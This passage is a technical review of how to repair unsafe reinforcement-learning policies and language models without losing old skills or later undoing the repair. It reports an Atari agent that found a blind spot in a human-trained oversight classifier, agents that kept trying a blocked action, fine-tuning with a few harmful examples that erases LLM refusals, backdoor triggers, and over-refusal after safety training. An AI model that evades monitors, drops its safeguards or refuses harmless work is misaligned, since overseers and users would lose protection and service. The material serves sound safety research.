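Wołczyk and colleagues judged the methods only by performance on the new task. They tested individual rooms and robot stages, but only those that the new task also required. A repair must also preserve skills that the failing scenarios don't use. The kickstarted NetHack agent earned twice the old score while solving almost none of the Sokoban puzzles. This is a success on the new task, but a developer with a retention set might count it as a regression.

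In all three experiments, an agent that made progress eventually returned to the far states, so it could also relearn its old skills there. A driver that trains only on junctions with vans never returns to roundabouts, so plain fine-tuning could do more lasting damage there than it did in these games. Stored states should help even more in such a repair, but the experiments don't test this, and they don't define unsafe states. It is hard to tell from a higher NetHack score how often the agent takes a fatal risk, and the kickstarted agent's scores ranged from about 1,000 to 50,000.

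### Memory and computation

Behavioural cloning and episodic memory store old data, while EWC and kickstarting store a copy of the old weights. EWC also stores one importance value per weight. It adds the least computation of the four, because the others process extra examples at every update.

The amount of old data needed can be small. On the robot arm, behavioural cloning normally used 10,000 stored samples, but 100 were enough to keep good performance, with a larger temporary drop at the start. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the screens vary more, larger buffers did best, though in some settings the difference disappeared. A driving policy has to cover far more kinds of situation than a robot arm with two old skills, so the robot-arm result is a poor guide to how many samples a car would need.

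### Can a penalty protect the fault as well?

Because the old policy is unsafe, a penalty for departing from it might preserve the collision along with everything else. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that retention can be harmful when the old policy is poor, since it stops the new one from improving.

The two-weight driver shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the repair raises the log-probability of braking in the failing state A and that developers add a divergence penalty of strength $\lambda$ in the same state. If the old policy brakes there with probability $q$, the best compromise is a braking probability of

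$$p = \frac{1 + \lambda q}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $q = 0.12$ and $\lambda = 1$, the repaired car brakes with probability 0.56, however long it trains. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.1 raises this to 0.92 but weakens the protection of earlier behaviour everywhere else. No single value of $\lambda$ gives both a complete repair and strong retention.

The solution is to apply the penalty only where the old behaviour is worth keeping. If the penalty covers state B and not A, the conflict disappears, because some weights make the car brake beside vans without changing how it drives at ordinary junctions. With behavioural cloning, developers leave failing scenarios out of the buffer. With EWC, they can leave out the same scenarios when calculating the importances, but the penalty still restricts every weight that the safe scenarios share with the failing ones. Kickstarting would need a filter that switches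 the penalty off in dangerous states.

### Anchoring a drone to its own safe behaviour

*AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a repair method for simulated drones that follow spoken-style instructions, such as a description of where to land. The policy has two billion weights and takes camera images and text as input. When it fails on a training route, the program returns to earlier moments of the flight and tries other actions, some from the policy and others from simple rules, such as climbing over an obstacle. The policy then flies on after each action. An action becomes a repair if the flight gets past the point of failure, or lands successfully, and does so again on a second attempt.

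Training on these repairs alone would teach the drone to manoeuvre all the time, since 30% of the repair actions are turns. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$L = (1-\lambda_n)\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,\,c)\sim D}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid o)\bigr] + \lambda_n\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim N}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(\hat{a}(o) \mid o)\bigr].$$

The first part raises the probability of the repair $c$ after the observation $o$. The second uses a set $N$ of observations from successful flights and trains the network to keep giving $\hat{a}(o)$, the action the policy preferred just before this round of repair. From the second round on, $D$ also includes some repairs from the previous round. Using the latest policy as the reference matters over several rounds, because training the drone to match the original policy or demonstrations could undo later improvements.

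After three rounds, the success rate on test routes had risen from 46.4% to 67.5%, and the share of flights ending in a collision had fallen from 38.6% to 19.1%. It is less clear how much of this depends on retention. When Wu and colleagues left the second part out of the first round, the success rate hardly changed, but collisions rose from 29.5% to 32.0%, and turns made up 19.6% of the drone's actions instead of 15.8%. Without the earlier repairs in the second round, success was 65.7% instead of 66.0%, and collisions were 22.6% instead of 21.3%. These effects are small, since chance alone can move the success rate by about two points between two tests of the same policy. One possible reason is that the program trains only a small part of the network, which may already limit forgetting.

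### When a state is wrongly judged safe

The agent may forget its behaviour in a safe state that is missing from the retained set, because nothing protects that behaviour during training. Training also preserves the fault in any unsafe state that is included by mistake, which can easily happen when developers judge a state by how the episode ended.

In the driving example, most junctions with a parked van have no cyclist behind the van, so the old policy drives past at full speed and nothing happens. A program that collects states from successful episodes will store these as examples of good driving, even though they look the same to the car's sensors as the failing scenarios. If the training data contain one such example for every corrected one, this is mathematically identical to a penalty in state A with $\lambda = 1$, and the car again brakes with probability 0.56. Adding more of the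 "successful" examples would lower that probability further. Developers therefore have to judge the action by what could have happened, for instance by testing the same junction with a cyclist behind the van.

One successful drone flight is weak evidence that every state in it is harmless, though many are. When Wu and colleagues tested one policy twice, the outcome changed on about a quarter of the routes. For a policy that succeeds half the time, this would mean that about one successful flight in four fails when repeated. The program flies every repair twice before accepting it, but does not check the retained actions this way. In the main experiment, the retained observations came from another policy's successful flights, so nobody had confirmed that the drone's own preferred action was safe in those places. Using flights by the original policy instead gave similar results.

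A correct judgement about whether an action is safe can also become wrong after a repair, because safety depends on what the agent does next. The actions that had led the original drone policy to fail worked in only 27% of cases when that policy continued from them, but in 57% to 67% of cases when a later policy did. These actions became safer, but a retained action could also become dangerous if the repaired policy no longer follows it with the right manoeuvre.

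### Mixing old demonstrations with corrections

*RoboCoEvo* uses the simplest form of rehearsal, training on equal shares of original demonstrations and corrections. The corrections accumulate from round to round, but the fixed share keeps them from crowding out the old data. The old examples show the demonstrator's actions rather than the policy's, so this method doesn't preserve the policy's mistakes if the demonstrations are good. However, developers must still have the original demonstrations and use them for half of each round's training.

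Rehearsal didn't make up for poor corrections. On a trash-pickup task, the original policy succeeded in 42.5% of runs. After training on corrections that a coding agent had worked out separately for each failure, it succeeded in only 20%. Using one shared correction program for each kind of failure gave 50%, and adding corrections from slightly altered failure states raised this to 58%. All three versions used about the same amount of old and new data, so the drop in the first probably came from corrections that solved similar situations in conflicting ways.

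The equal shares also didn't guarantee steady progress. On a task with mousetraps, the robot succeeded in 8 of 40 runs before the repair, 10 after the first round and 7 after the second. These counts are too small to establish forgetting, and a score for partial completion rose throughout. The main ablation experiments vary the type of correction but keep the ratio fixed, so they don't test whether half is the right share.

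### A separate policy for the failures

The surest way to keep the old network's behaviour is to leave its weights unchanged. *DeFIX* (Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues, 2022) did this with a simulated car whose network had learned from demonstrations when to brake, while conventional controllers handled steering and speed. When another vehicle was stuck in its lane, the car stopped behind it and never moved again. Training that network further could not have fixed this, because it controlled only whether the car braked.

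The researchers picked one of these scenes and trained a new policy on it by reinforcement learning. This policy could brake, keep its lane or change lanes to either side. A third network, the *classifier*, then learned to use the camera image, the car's speed and its route to choose between the two policies at each moment. To train it, the researchers ran the old policy and used the simulator's reward to label each moment. A positive reward meant the old policy should stay in control, and a negative reward meant it had failed and the new policy was needed.

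With the added policy, the car got past all six scenes with stuck vehicles, although that policy had trained on only one of them. On long routes, average completion rose from 75.4% to 89.6%, and the driving score, which multiplies completion by a penalty factor for traffic violations, rose from 33.2 to 39.4. The score divided by completion is about 0.44 both before and after, so the car drove further but its average penalty for violations stayed about the same. Dagdanov and colleagues trained and tested everything on the same map, which gave the classifier an advantage.

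Even with the old weights unchanged, the car may not behave as before, because the classifier can hand over control at the wrong moment. Such a mistake could be serious, since the new policy on its own completed only 5.2% of the long routes. The car also has to store a separate new policy for each kind of failure, and the developers must retrain the classifier from scratch every time they add one.

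### Small modules for hard cases

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduce this cost with a method called R2SE. They freeze the old driving network and add *low-rank adapters*, small sets of trainable weights that modify its existing layers. If $W$ is a layer's old weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the modified layer uses

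$$W + \frac{1}{r}AB,$$

where $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. For $d = 512$ and $r = 8$, the adapter has 8,192 weights and the original layer 262,144. Removing the adapter restores the old policy exactly.

The adapters train by reinforcement learning on the hardest 1% of driving scenes, together with some ordinary scenes and the original imitation objective. Several adapters learn side by side. When they give similar answers, the car uses their average. When they disagree, the program treats the situation as unfamiliar to them and falls back to the old policy. (The formula printed in the paper switches in the opposite direction from this explanation, so the exact rule is uncertain.)

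On a benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort into one score out of 100, the old policy scored 87.0. The adapters raised this to 89.7 when the car used them all the time and to 91.6 with the fallback. Using a simple percentile rule to decide when to fall back gave only 87.9, which was worse than using the adapters all the time. Adapters trained without the imitation objective made the car safer but slower than the old policy, because they affected ordinary driving too, even though the old weights were frozen.

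Liu and colleagues also compared R2SE with EWC, which scored 88.6 and preserved general driving well but left more hard cases unsolved than any other method they tested. The weights that EWC protected were apparently also needed for the repair, which is the practical objection to retention penalties. EWC also required much more computation than the adapters, though it required little in the earlier comparison, where the alternatives were methods that replay data or query the old policy.

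Falling back to the old policy is safe only in situations that policy can handle. A new kind of dangerous scene is likely to make the adapters disagree, and the car then returns to the old policy, which may fail there. The disagreement measures only how well the adapters can handle the scene, so it can't show whether the fallback is safe.

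## Does a repair survive later training?

The retention methods in the previous section protect old skills from the repair. But the repair is also learned behaviour, so later training to teach the agent a new town or fix another fault can overwrite it. Repairs are especially vulnerable because an agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops collecting data about it.

### Why success removes the evidence

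After a good repair, the two-weight driver might have the weights $(-3, 6)$. It brakes with probability 0.95 beside a van (state A) and 0.05 at an ordinary junction (state B). Suppose its developers now train it only on ordinary junctions, to make it drive on more reliably:

$$w \leftarrow w - P(\text{brake} \mid x_B)\, x_B.$$

These steps change only the first weight, but the car's behaviour beside vans depends on that weight too. After 400 steps, the car brakes at about 0.2% of ordinary junctions. Its probability of braking beside a van has fallen to about 0.5, and after 1,100 steps it is 0.27. The developers have lost the repair, while the car's behaviour at ordinary junctions has improved by less than five percentage points.

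Later training may undo the repair even if it includes vans. The repaired car brakes beside them and arrives safely, as the program's estimate $V$ predicted, so the term $(R_t - V)$ in the policy-gradient update is close to zero and the update barely reinforces braking. A Q-learning agent that always brakes beside vans gets no new evidence about the value of keeping its speed there, but updates from other situations still shift its estimate of that value. Once the estimate rises above the one for braking, the car drives on and eventually crashes. The crash teaches it to brake again, and the cycle can repeat.

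### Agents that returned to known dangers

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) first described this cycle in a 2016 version. Its toy problem, Adventure Seeker, places a player on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, with some noise, and earns a reward equal to the new height. The hill has a fatal drop beyond either end. The best policy is to climb almost to the top and then step back whenever the edge gets too close.

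A deep Q-learning agent quickly learned to avoid the drop. With further training, it began always moving right and fell again. On Cart Pole, the same kind of agent eventually failed at a constant rate. A large penalty for falling doesn't solve the problem, because it has no effect once the replay buffer no longer contains any falls. Even if the buffer keeps everything, falls become a tiny share of it.

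Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the *fear model* $F$, which predicts the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the program permanently stores the states just before it. The fear model trains on equal shares of these states and safe ones. Its prediction then lowers the target for the agent's Q-values:

$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1}).$$

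(The paper omits the discount factor here.) The agent now receives a penalty whenever it approaches the edge, so it can keep learning to avoid the edge without having to fall.

With the fear model, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart Pole, a warning five steps ahead often came too late to keep the pole from falling, so the team extended it to twenty. Rehearsal alone, which drew catastrophic states more often from the buffer, did no better than ordinary Q-learning. In the Atari game Asteroids, the fear model reduced the number of lives lost. In Seaquest, the agent scored more but died about as often as before, perhaps because the extra points outweighed the penalty.

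The penalty can also make an agent too cautious. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear model is accurate, the average reward falls by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of time that the best policy spends near danger. In Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ was 40, so if the best policy spent 1% of its time near danger, the bound would be 0.4.

### An agent that kept attempting a blocked action

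In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at why agents return to known dangers. They trained an agent to play Pong and declared the bottom of the screen off limits. For about four hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any move into this zone. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked move.

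The agent mastered Pong without ever entering the zone, but it kept trying to enter about once every hundred episodes. To find out why, the team switched off learning, random actions, or both. The table gives the number of attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, following its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

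Switching off learning removed three quarters of the attempts at the forbidden action. The rest came from random choice and stopped only when the agent also took its most probable action every time. Random choice can't be the main cause, because removing it while learning continued led to more attempts. The probability of the forbidden action also kept changing after the agent had mastered the game, ranging from $10^{-9}$ to 0.3. A safety test of such an agent therefore applies only to the exact weights tested.

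The experiment also shows how quickly examples of dangerous behavior become rare. Early in training, about one observation in 166 was an attempt to enter the zone, compared with about one in 100,000 after the agent learned to avoid it. A person needs 0.8 seconds to label each observation, so collecting the 120 attempts used to train the classifier would have taken 110 days at the later rate instead of four hours.

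A classifier that is never removed protects against forgetting, but with continued training the agent can find the classifier's weaknesses. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the agent replay an easy level for extra points. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where an early version of the classifier failed to recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to the rate seen without oversight. Correcting mistakes in the training labels and retraining the classifier reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

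### Which safety behaviours last in language models?

Since 2023, several teams have found that fine-tuning a language model on other data weakens its trained refusals of harmful requests. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten harmful examples can be enough to do this to a GPT model, for less than $0.20. Ordinary data can also weaken refusals, though usually less.

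The usual remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing some safety examples into the later training. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which examples work best. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and a small number of safety examples. Some sets of safety examples were chosen at random, while others contained only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over kinds of harm. The table gives the average harmfulness of the model's answers to dangerous requests, from 0 (harmless) to 4.

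| Safety examples added | Random examples | Refusals across kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Careful selection helped most at around 150 safety examples, but 250 random examples did better than 150 selected ones. Selection is therefore mainly useful when safety examples are hard to get. Adding too many made models refuse harmless requests. The results don't include the model's score before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of this safety the examples preserved and how much they added.

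In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) instead looked at the wording of safe answers. Refusals are often nearly identical. About half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful requests began with the same five words, while the most common opening to its ordinary answers appeared in only about 1% of them. The team suspected that a model can learn a stock phrase like this without connecting it to the meaning of the request, which would make the phrase easy to overwrite.

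Models were trained to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a *natural* response that explained what was wrong with the particular request. They learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The fixed refusal produced a gradient about eight times as large as the natural responses did, so it required a much bigger change from the model's existing way of writing.

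To test whether safe behavior lasts, the team taught three models to respond safely and then fine-tuned them on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
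| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Natural responses gave a better final result than fixed refusals on all three models, but part of the advantage comes from a better start. On Qwen, the harmful share rose by 30 percentage points with natural responses and by 26 with fixed refusals. The evidence for better retention is clearer on Llama. When the team trained Llama on maths problems instead of ordinary instructions, its refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural responses. Llama therefore kept about a quarter of its refusals with fixed refusals and about half with natural responses.

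It isn't clear which property of the natural responses helps. They are longer, more varied, more closely tied to the request, and also more probable under the original model. One experiment kept the pool of safe answers the same and changed only the method of choosing among them. After later training, 58.6% of the model's answers were harmful when the chosen answers were the most probable under the original model, compared with 65.8% when they were the least probable. The difference supports the team's explanation, but it is small, and most of the safety disappeared in both cases.

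### Why did safety training persist in one study?

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found much less forgetting in language models that use tools. It used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose. The safe response is to ask for the dose instead of guessing.

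Plaut used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Four models trained first on pairs chosen for safety and then on pairs chosen for helpfulness. If $S$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $H$ after helpfulness training alone and $SH$ after both in that order, the share of the safety gain that persists is

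$$\frac{SH - H}{S - H}.$$

A value of 1 means that the second stage caused no loss, and 0 means that it removed the whole gain. The average was 0.84, and individual models and settings ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second instead, it removed almost all of the gain in helpfulness.

The type of safe behaviour explains the difference from the earlier studies better than tool use does, because other research that Plaut cites found that tool-using agents also lose their refusals of harmful requests. A refusal conflicts directly with later training to follow instructions. In Plaut's tasks, asking for missing details and offering clear options typically scores 3 out of 3 for safety and 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, while a complete refusal scores 3 and 0. Helpfulness training therefore discourages such questions less than refusals. But this can't be the whole explanation, because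 the training setups that improved safety most also tended to reduce helpfulness most.

The later training data differed as well. Plaut's agents trained for helpfulness on the same 72 tasks on which they had learned safety, and the helpfulness scores in the data had almost no correlation with the safety scores. The agents therefore kept seeing situations where caution mattered, and the training did not consistently push them to be less cautious. In the other studies, later training used ordinary instructions, database queries or maths.

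Teaching safety with DPO doesn't guarantee that it survives later training. In one experiment in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues used DPO to reduce a Mistral model's rate of harmful answers to 0.06%. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions then raised the rate to 75.4%. In Plaut's study, the second stage also used DPO, with a penalty for moving away from the safety-trained model. Plaut argues that the penalty can't explain the result, because an equally strong penalty in the first stage allowed a much larger change. Supervised fine-tuning on the same helpfulness data might still have done more damage.

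Perhaps the helpfulness training was too weak. After both stages, the agents were still less helpful than agents trained on helpfulness alone, so they had not fully learned to be helpful. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. A stricter test would continue training until both groups were equally helpful and then compare their safety, much as Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting at equal performance on the new task.

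### Does quick recovery mean that the behaviour was still there?

Zhang and colleagues claim in *Safety at One Shot* that a single example can restore the safety a model has lost. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmful answers, then trained each model for ten passes on one refusal, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that each model answered.

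| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

Performance on other tasks hardly changed. GPT-4.1, which had become less safe after training on database queries, also recovered fully, though OpenAI's service required at least ten examples. On Llama 2, an example with a general refusal reduced harmful answers from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but one with a refusal about malware reduced them only to 16.4%.

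The team attributes the recovery to the shape of the gradient. In a typical weight matrix, 20 directions contained between 86% and 95% of the gradient's squared size, depending on the model. The gradient from one general refusal also pointed in largely the same direction as the average over many refusals. Training on one example can therefore have much of the effect of training on a large set. This fits the evidence that refusals are formulaic, and it suggests that whatever makes them easy to restore may also make them easy to remove.

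Quick recovery might mean that harmful training had only suppressed the old behaviour. To test this, researchers could give the same single example to a model that had never learned to refuse. If that model learned equally fast, the recovery would not be evidence that the old behaviour had survived. The main experiments in *Safety at One Shot* don't include this comparison. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* shows that fixed refusals are easy to learn from scratch, but its experiment used many examples, so it doesn't explain how one could be enough.

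The test may also be too shallow, because a model can pass by refusing anything that looks dangerous, without regaining its earlier judgement. All three models in the table answered fewer harmful requests than they had before the harmful training, so the single example did more than restore the old behaviour. The checks on usefulness covered database queries, maths, summaries, general knowledge and conversation, but none was designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

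One result does show that the recovery extends beyond the training example. The team had taught some models to give harmful answers when a request contained a secret trigger. Training Llama on a refusal example without the trigger reduced these answers from 92.7% to zero. This still doesn't show whether the model recovered its earlier behaviour or learned a new, general tendency to refuse.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues used a simple classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones based on the network's internal activity, with about 99.7% accuracy. But the classifier did equally well on the base model, which had received no safety training. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets, so the classifier may have relied on style or topic. The result therefore doesn't show that a trained safety behaviour survives after the model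 stops refusing.

Because recovery is quick, developers can easily repeat the repair after each round of training, provided they test for the fault each time. The main experiments end with the recovery, so it is unknown whether the restored refusals would last longer than the original ones.

### Agents that keep learning after deployment

Repeating the repair is harder if the agent never stops training. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, study agents that have to adapt to changing conditions and stay safe throughout. They require the policy $\pi$ to satisfy two conditions for every earlier task $k$:

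$$V_{\pi}^{(k)}(s) \ge V_{\pi_k^*}^{(k)}(s) - \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\pi}^{(k)}(s) \le d^{(k)}.$$

The first condition limits how much return the policy may lose compared with $\pi_k^*$, the best policy the agent had found for that task. The second keeps the expected safety cost $C$ below a limit $d$ and also applies to the current task. A repaired agent could meet the first condition but fail the second if it still completes its old tasks but no longer does so safely.

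In one benchmark, a simulated running robot must stay below about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses a front or back leg or gets the missing one back. The intact body returns several times, which tests whether the robot can still run safely with it. In another benchmark, a robot arm must learn a series of household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug.

Existing methods generally failed to keep the agents safe and prevent forgetting at the same time. Safe-learning methods usually assume that conditions stay the same, and methods against forgetting don't enforce safety limits. Coursey and colleagues tried two ways of combining these approaches, both based on elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, but they only partly resolved the conflict.

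The benchmarks are also easier than many real deployments because the agent is told when conditions change and the safety limits apply to expected costs, which allows occasional violations. A limit on the average isn't enough for a car that must never hit a cyclist, since forgetting the safe behaviour even briefly could be fatal.

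## How can one tell whether a fix holds in unseen situations?

A repaired agent that passes its training scenarios may have learned to handle only those. To judge whether it has become safer, developers have to estimate how many of its other failures the repair removes, how many new ones it causes, and how often each kind of scenario occurs in deployment.

### Four measures of a repair

Let $f(z)$ be 1 if the repaired policy fails in scenario $z$ and 0 if it passes. With $S$ for the repair set, $H$ for the held-out failures and $K$ for the retention set, three of the measures are simple proportions:

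$$r_S = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z \in S} f(z), \qquad r_H = 1 - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{z \in H} f(z), \qquad g = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{z \in K} f(z).$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of scenarios in $S$. The repair rates $r_S$ and $r_H$ are the shares of old failures that the new policy handles correctly. The regression rate $g$ is the share of previously correct scenarios in which it now fails.

The fourth measure is the change in the overall failure rate. If the old policy fails in a share $p$ of deployment scenarios, the repaired policy fails in a share

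$$p' = p\,(1 - r_H) + (1-p)\,g,$$

and the change is $p' - p = (1-p)\,g - p\,r_H$. The formula uses $r_H$ and not $r_S$ because a deployed agent rarely meets an exact copy of a training scene.

Research on continual learning has similar measures. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, write $R_{i,j}$ for a model's accuracy on task $j$ after it has trained on task $i$. For $T$ tasks in sequence, they define backward and forward transfer as

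$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\bigl(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\bigr), \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\bigl(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\bigr),$$

where $b_i$ is the accuracy of an untrained network on task $i$. Backward transfer measures what later training does to earlier tasks, and a large negative value is catastrophic forgetting. In a repair, the old behaviour is task 1 and the failing scenarios are task 2. The old policy passes everything in the retention set, so backward transfer measured there is simply $-g$. Over all the old scenarios, it could be zero despite many regressions, because improvements elsewhere would cancel them.

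Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps on a task the model has not yet practised, such as the held-out failures. For a repair, the old policy is a more sensible baseline than an untrained network. Since the old policy fails all of these scenarios, forward transfer measured against it equals $r_H$.

Papers don't use the terms "forward transfer" and "backward transfer" consistently. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) measures forward transfer after training on the new task, by comparing the model with a separate one trained on that task alone. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which has the opposite sign to backward transfer, so lower values are better.

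### A repair that makes the agent less safe

Suppose a policy fails in 2% of deployment scenarios. After a repair, it passes 95 of the 100 failures it trained on and 30 of 50 held-out ones, but it fails 30 of 1,000 scenarios that it used to pass. The repair rates are therefore 95% and 60%, and the regression rate is 3%. The new overall failure rate is

$$p' = 0.02 \times 0.4 + 0.98 \times 0.03 = 0.0374,$$

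or about 3.7%. The table shows the same result for 100,000 deployment scenarios.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Old failures that remain | 2,000 | 800 |
| New failures | 0 | 2,940 |
| All failures | 2,000 | 3,740 |

The agent now handles 95% of the scenarios that the developers set out to fix, but it fails almost twice as often overall. The new failures alone would have made it less safe, even if the repair had removed every old one. Before the repair, the agent succeeded in 49 scenarios for every one it failed, so a small regression rate adds more failures than the repair removes.

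The repair breaks even when $(1-p)\,g = p\,r_H$, which gives a regression rate of

$$g^* = \frac{p\,r_H}{1-p} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.98} \approx 0.0122.$$

So the repair helps only if it breaks fewer than about 1.2% of the scenarios that used to work. This limit is stricter when the original fault is rarer. For a policy that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, the same 60% repair rate allows only six regressions in 100,000 scenarios.

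To show that the regression rate is below 1.2%, developers need enough trials without a regression. If the true rate were $g^*$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials would be $(1-g^*)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-g^*)} \approx \frac{3}{g^*} \approx 245.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. After 245 trials without a regression, developers can say with 95% confidence that the regression rate is below the break-even point. If they see one regression, they need about 390 trials in total to make the same claim. Both numbers are based on a repair rate of exactly 60%. With only 50 held-out failures, the true repair rate could plausibly be as low as 46%, in which case developers would need about 320 trials without a regression.

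These calculations assume that the test sets represent deployment. Suppose 40 of the 50 held-out failures involve vans and 10 involve low sun, and the repair fixes 28 of the van failures but only 2 of the low-sun failures. The repair rate is 60% on the test set, but it would be 45% on the road if the two kinds were equally common there. Developers who know how common each kind is can correct for this by weighting the results. Failures found by deliberate search need such a correction too, because a search targets weak points instead of sampling traffic as it occurs. The formula also counts every failure equally, so serious and minor collisions need separate rates.

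### Would the old policy have passed as well?

An agent that fails a scenario once may pass it on the next attempt without any repair. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this effect in experiments with a policy that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The team recorded the policy's failures, and a person took over shortly before or after things went wrong and completed the task. The team then trained copies of the policy on 2,320 of these recoveries and, for comparison, gave one copy the same number of updates on the original demonstrations. They restarted every version from held-out failures.

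| Version | Recovers from held-out failures | Succeeds from ordinary starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| More training on old demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Training on recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Equal mix of both | 45.3% | 27.5% |

The unchanged policy recovered from 22% of its own failures. Its actions are partly random, and because a time limit defined the failures, some of the recovered attempts may only have needed more time. The 51.9% figure therefore overstates the effect of the recovery data. The gain over the same amount of training on the old demonstrations is 29.4 percentage points.

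A retention set has the opposite bias, because the old policy would fail some of the set's scenarios on a second attempt. To separate these effects from the repair, developers should run the old policy again on both sets. The two biases cancel out in the formula for the overall failure rate if both sets come from one run of the old policy on randomly chosen deployment scenarios.

After training on recoveries, the robot's ordinary success rate fell by 30 points. Part of the drop was due to slowness, since the person had steered the robot more slowly than the original demonstrators did, and 73.5% of attempts ran out of time. Under a stricter time limit, the version trained on the equal mix retained hardly more of its ordinary success than the one trained only on recoveries. A regression rate therefore depends on what counts as a pass, and developers should set that definition before they see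 the results. The failures here are unfinished tasks, not safety violations, and the team trained each version only once.

### Keeping near-copies on one side

Held-out failures are a useful test only if they differ from those in the repair set. Suppose a developer has 150 failures, ten at each of 15 junctions, and randomly assigns 100 to the repair set and 50 to the test. Almost every held-out failure will have a near-copy from the same junction in the repair set, so the agent can pass the test by remembering what to do at each junction.

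The remedy is to divide the failures in groups and keep each group on one side. The best grouping depends on what the developers want to claim:

- By place: all failures from ten junctions go into the repair set, and those from the other five go into the test. This shows whether the repair works at new junctions.
- By cause: failures with vans train the repair, and failures with hedges or low sun test it. This shows whether the agent has learned more than to slow down for vans.
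- By generator: failures from one search program train the repair, and failures from another program or from road tests check it. This guards against habits of the first program, such as always placing the cyclist at the same distance.

Altered versions of one failure should also stay together in either the training or the test data, as should different moments from one run. Li and colleagues did this in their small development set, keeping all ten recoveries from each failure together. Their main split uses different random seeds for training and testing but the same tasks and layouts, so the gain of 29.4 points applies to new runs of familiar tasks.

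Grouping also shows how little evidence a large test can contain. If the 50 held-out failures come from five junctions and the repair either works or fails at a whole junction, then "30 of 50" means three junctions out of five, and the true repair rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Li and colleagues allow for this by calculating uncertainty over the ten families of tasks instead of the individual runs, which gives a range of 17 to 45 points for the gain. Likewise, 245 clean trials at five junctions don't justify a claim about junctions in general.

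### A graded test

Developers can find out where a repair stops working by testing it in situations increasingly far from the training data. A single held-out score doesn't show where that happens.

| Step | Example for the van case | What a failure here suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same scenario, new random draws | Same junction and van, slightly different timing and sensor noise | The agent learned one exact sequence |
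| Varied parameters | Faster or slower cyclists, longer vans, a wet road | The repair works only in a narrow range |
| New place | A junction that was not in the repair set | The agent learned particular junctions |
| New kind of situation, same hazard | A child behind a hedge | The agent learned about vans, not about hidden people |

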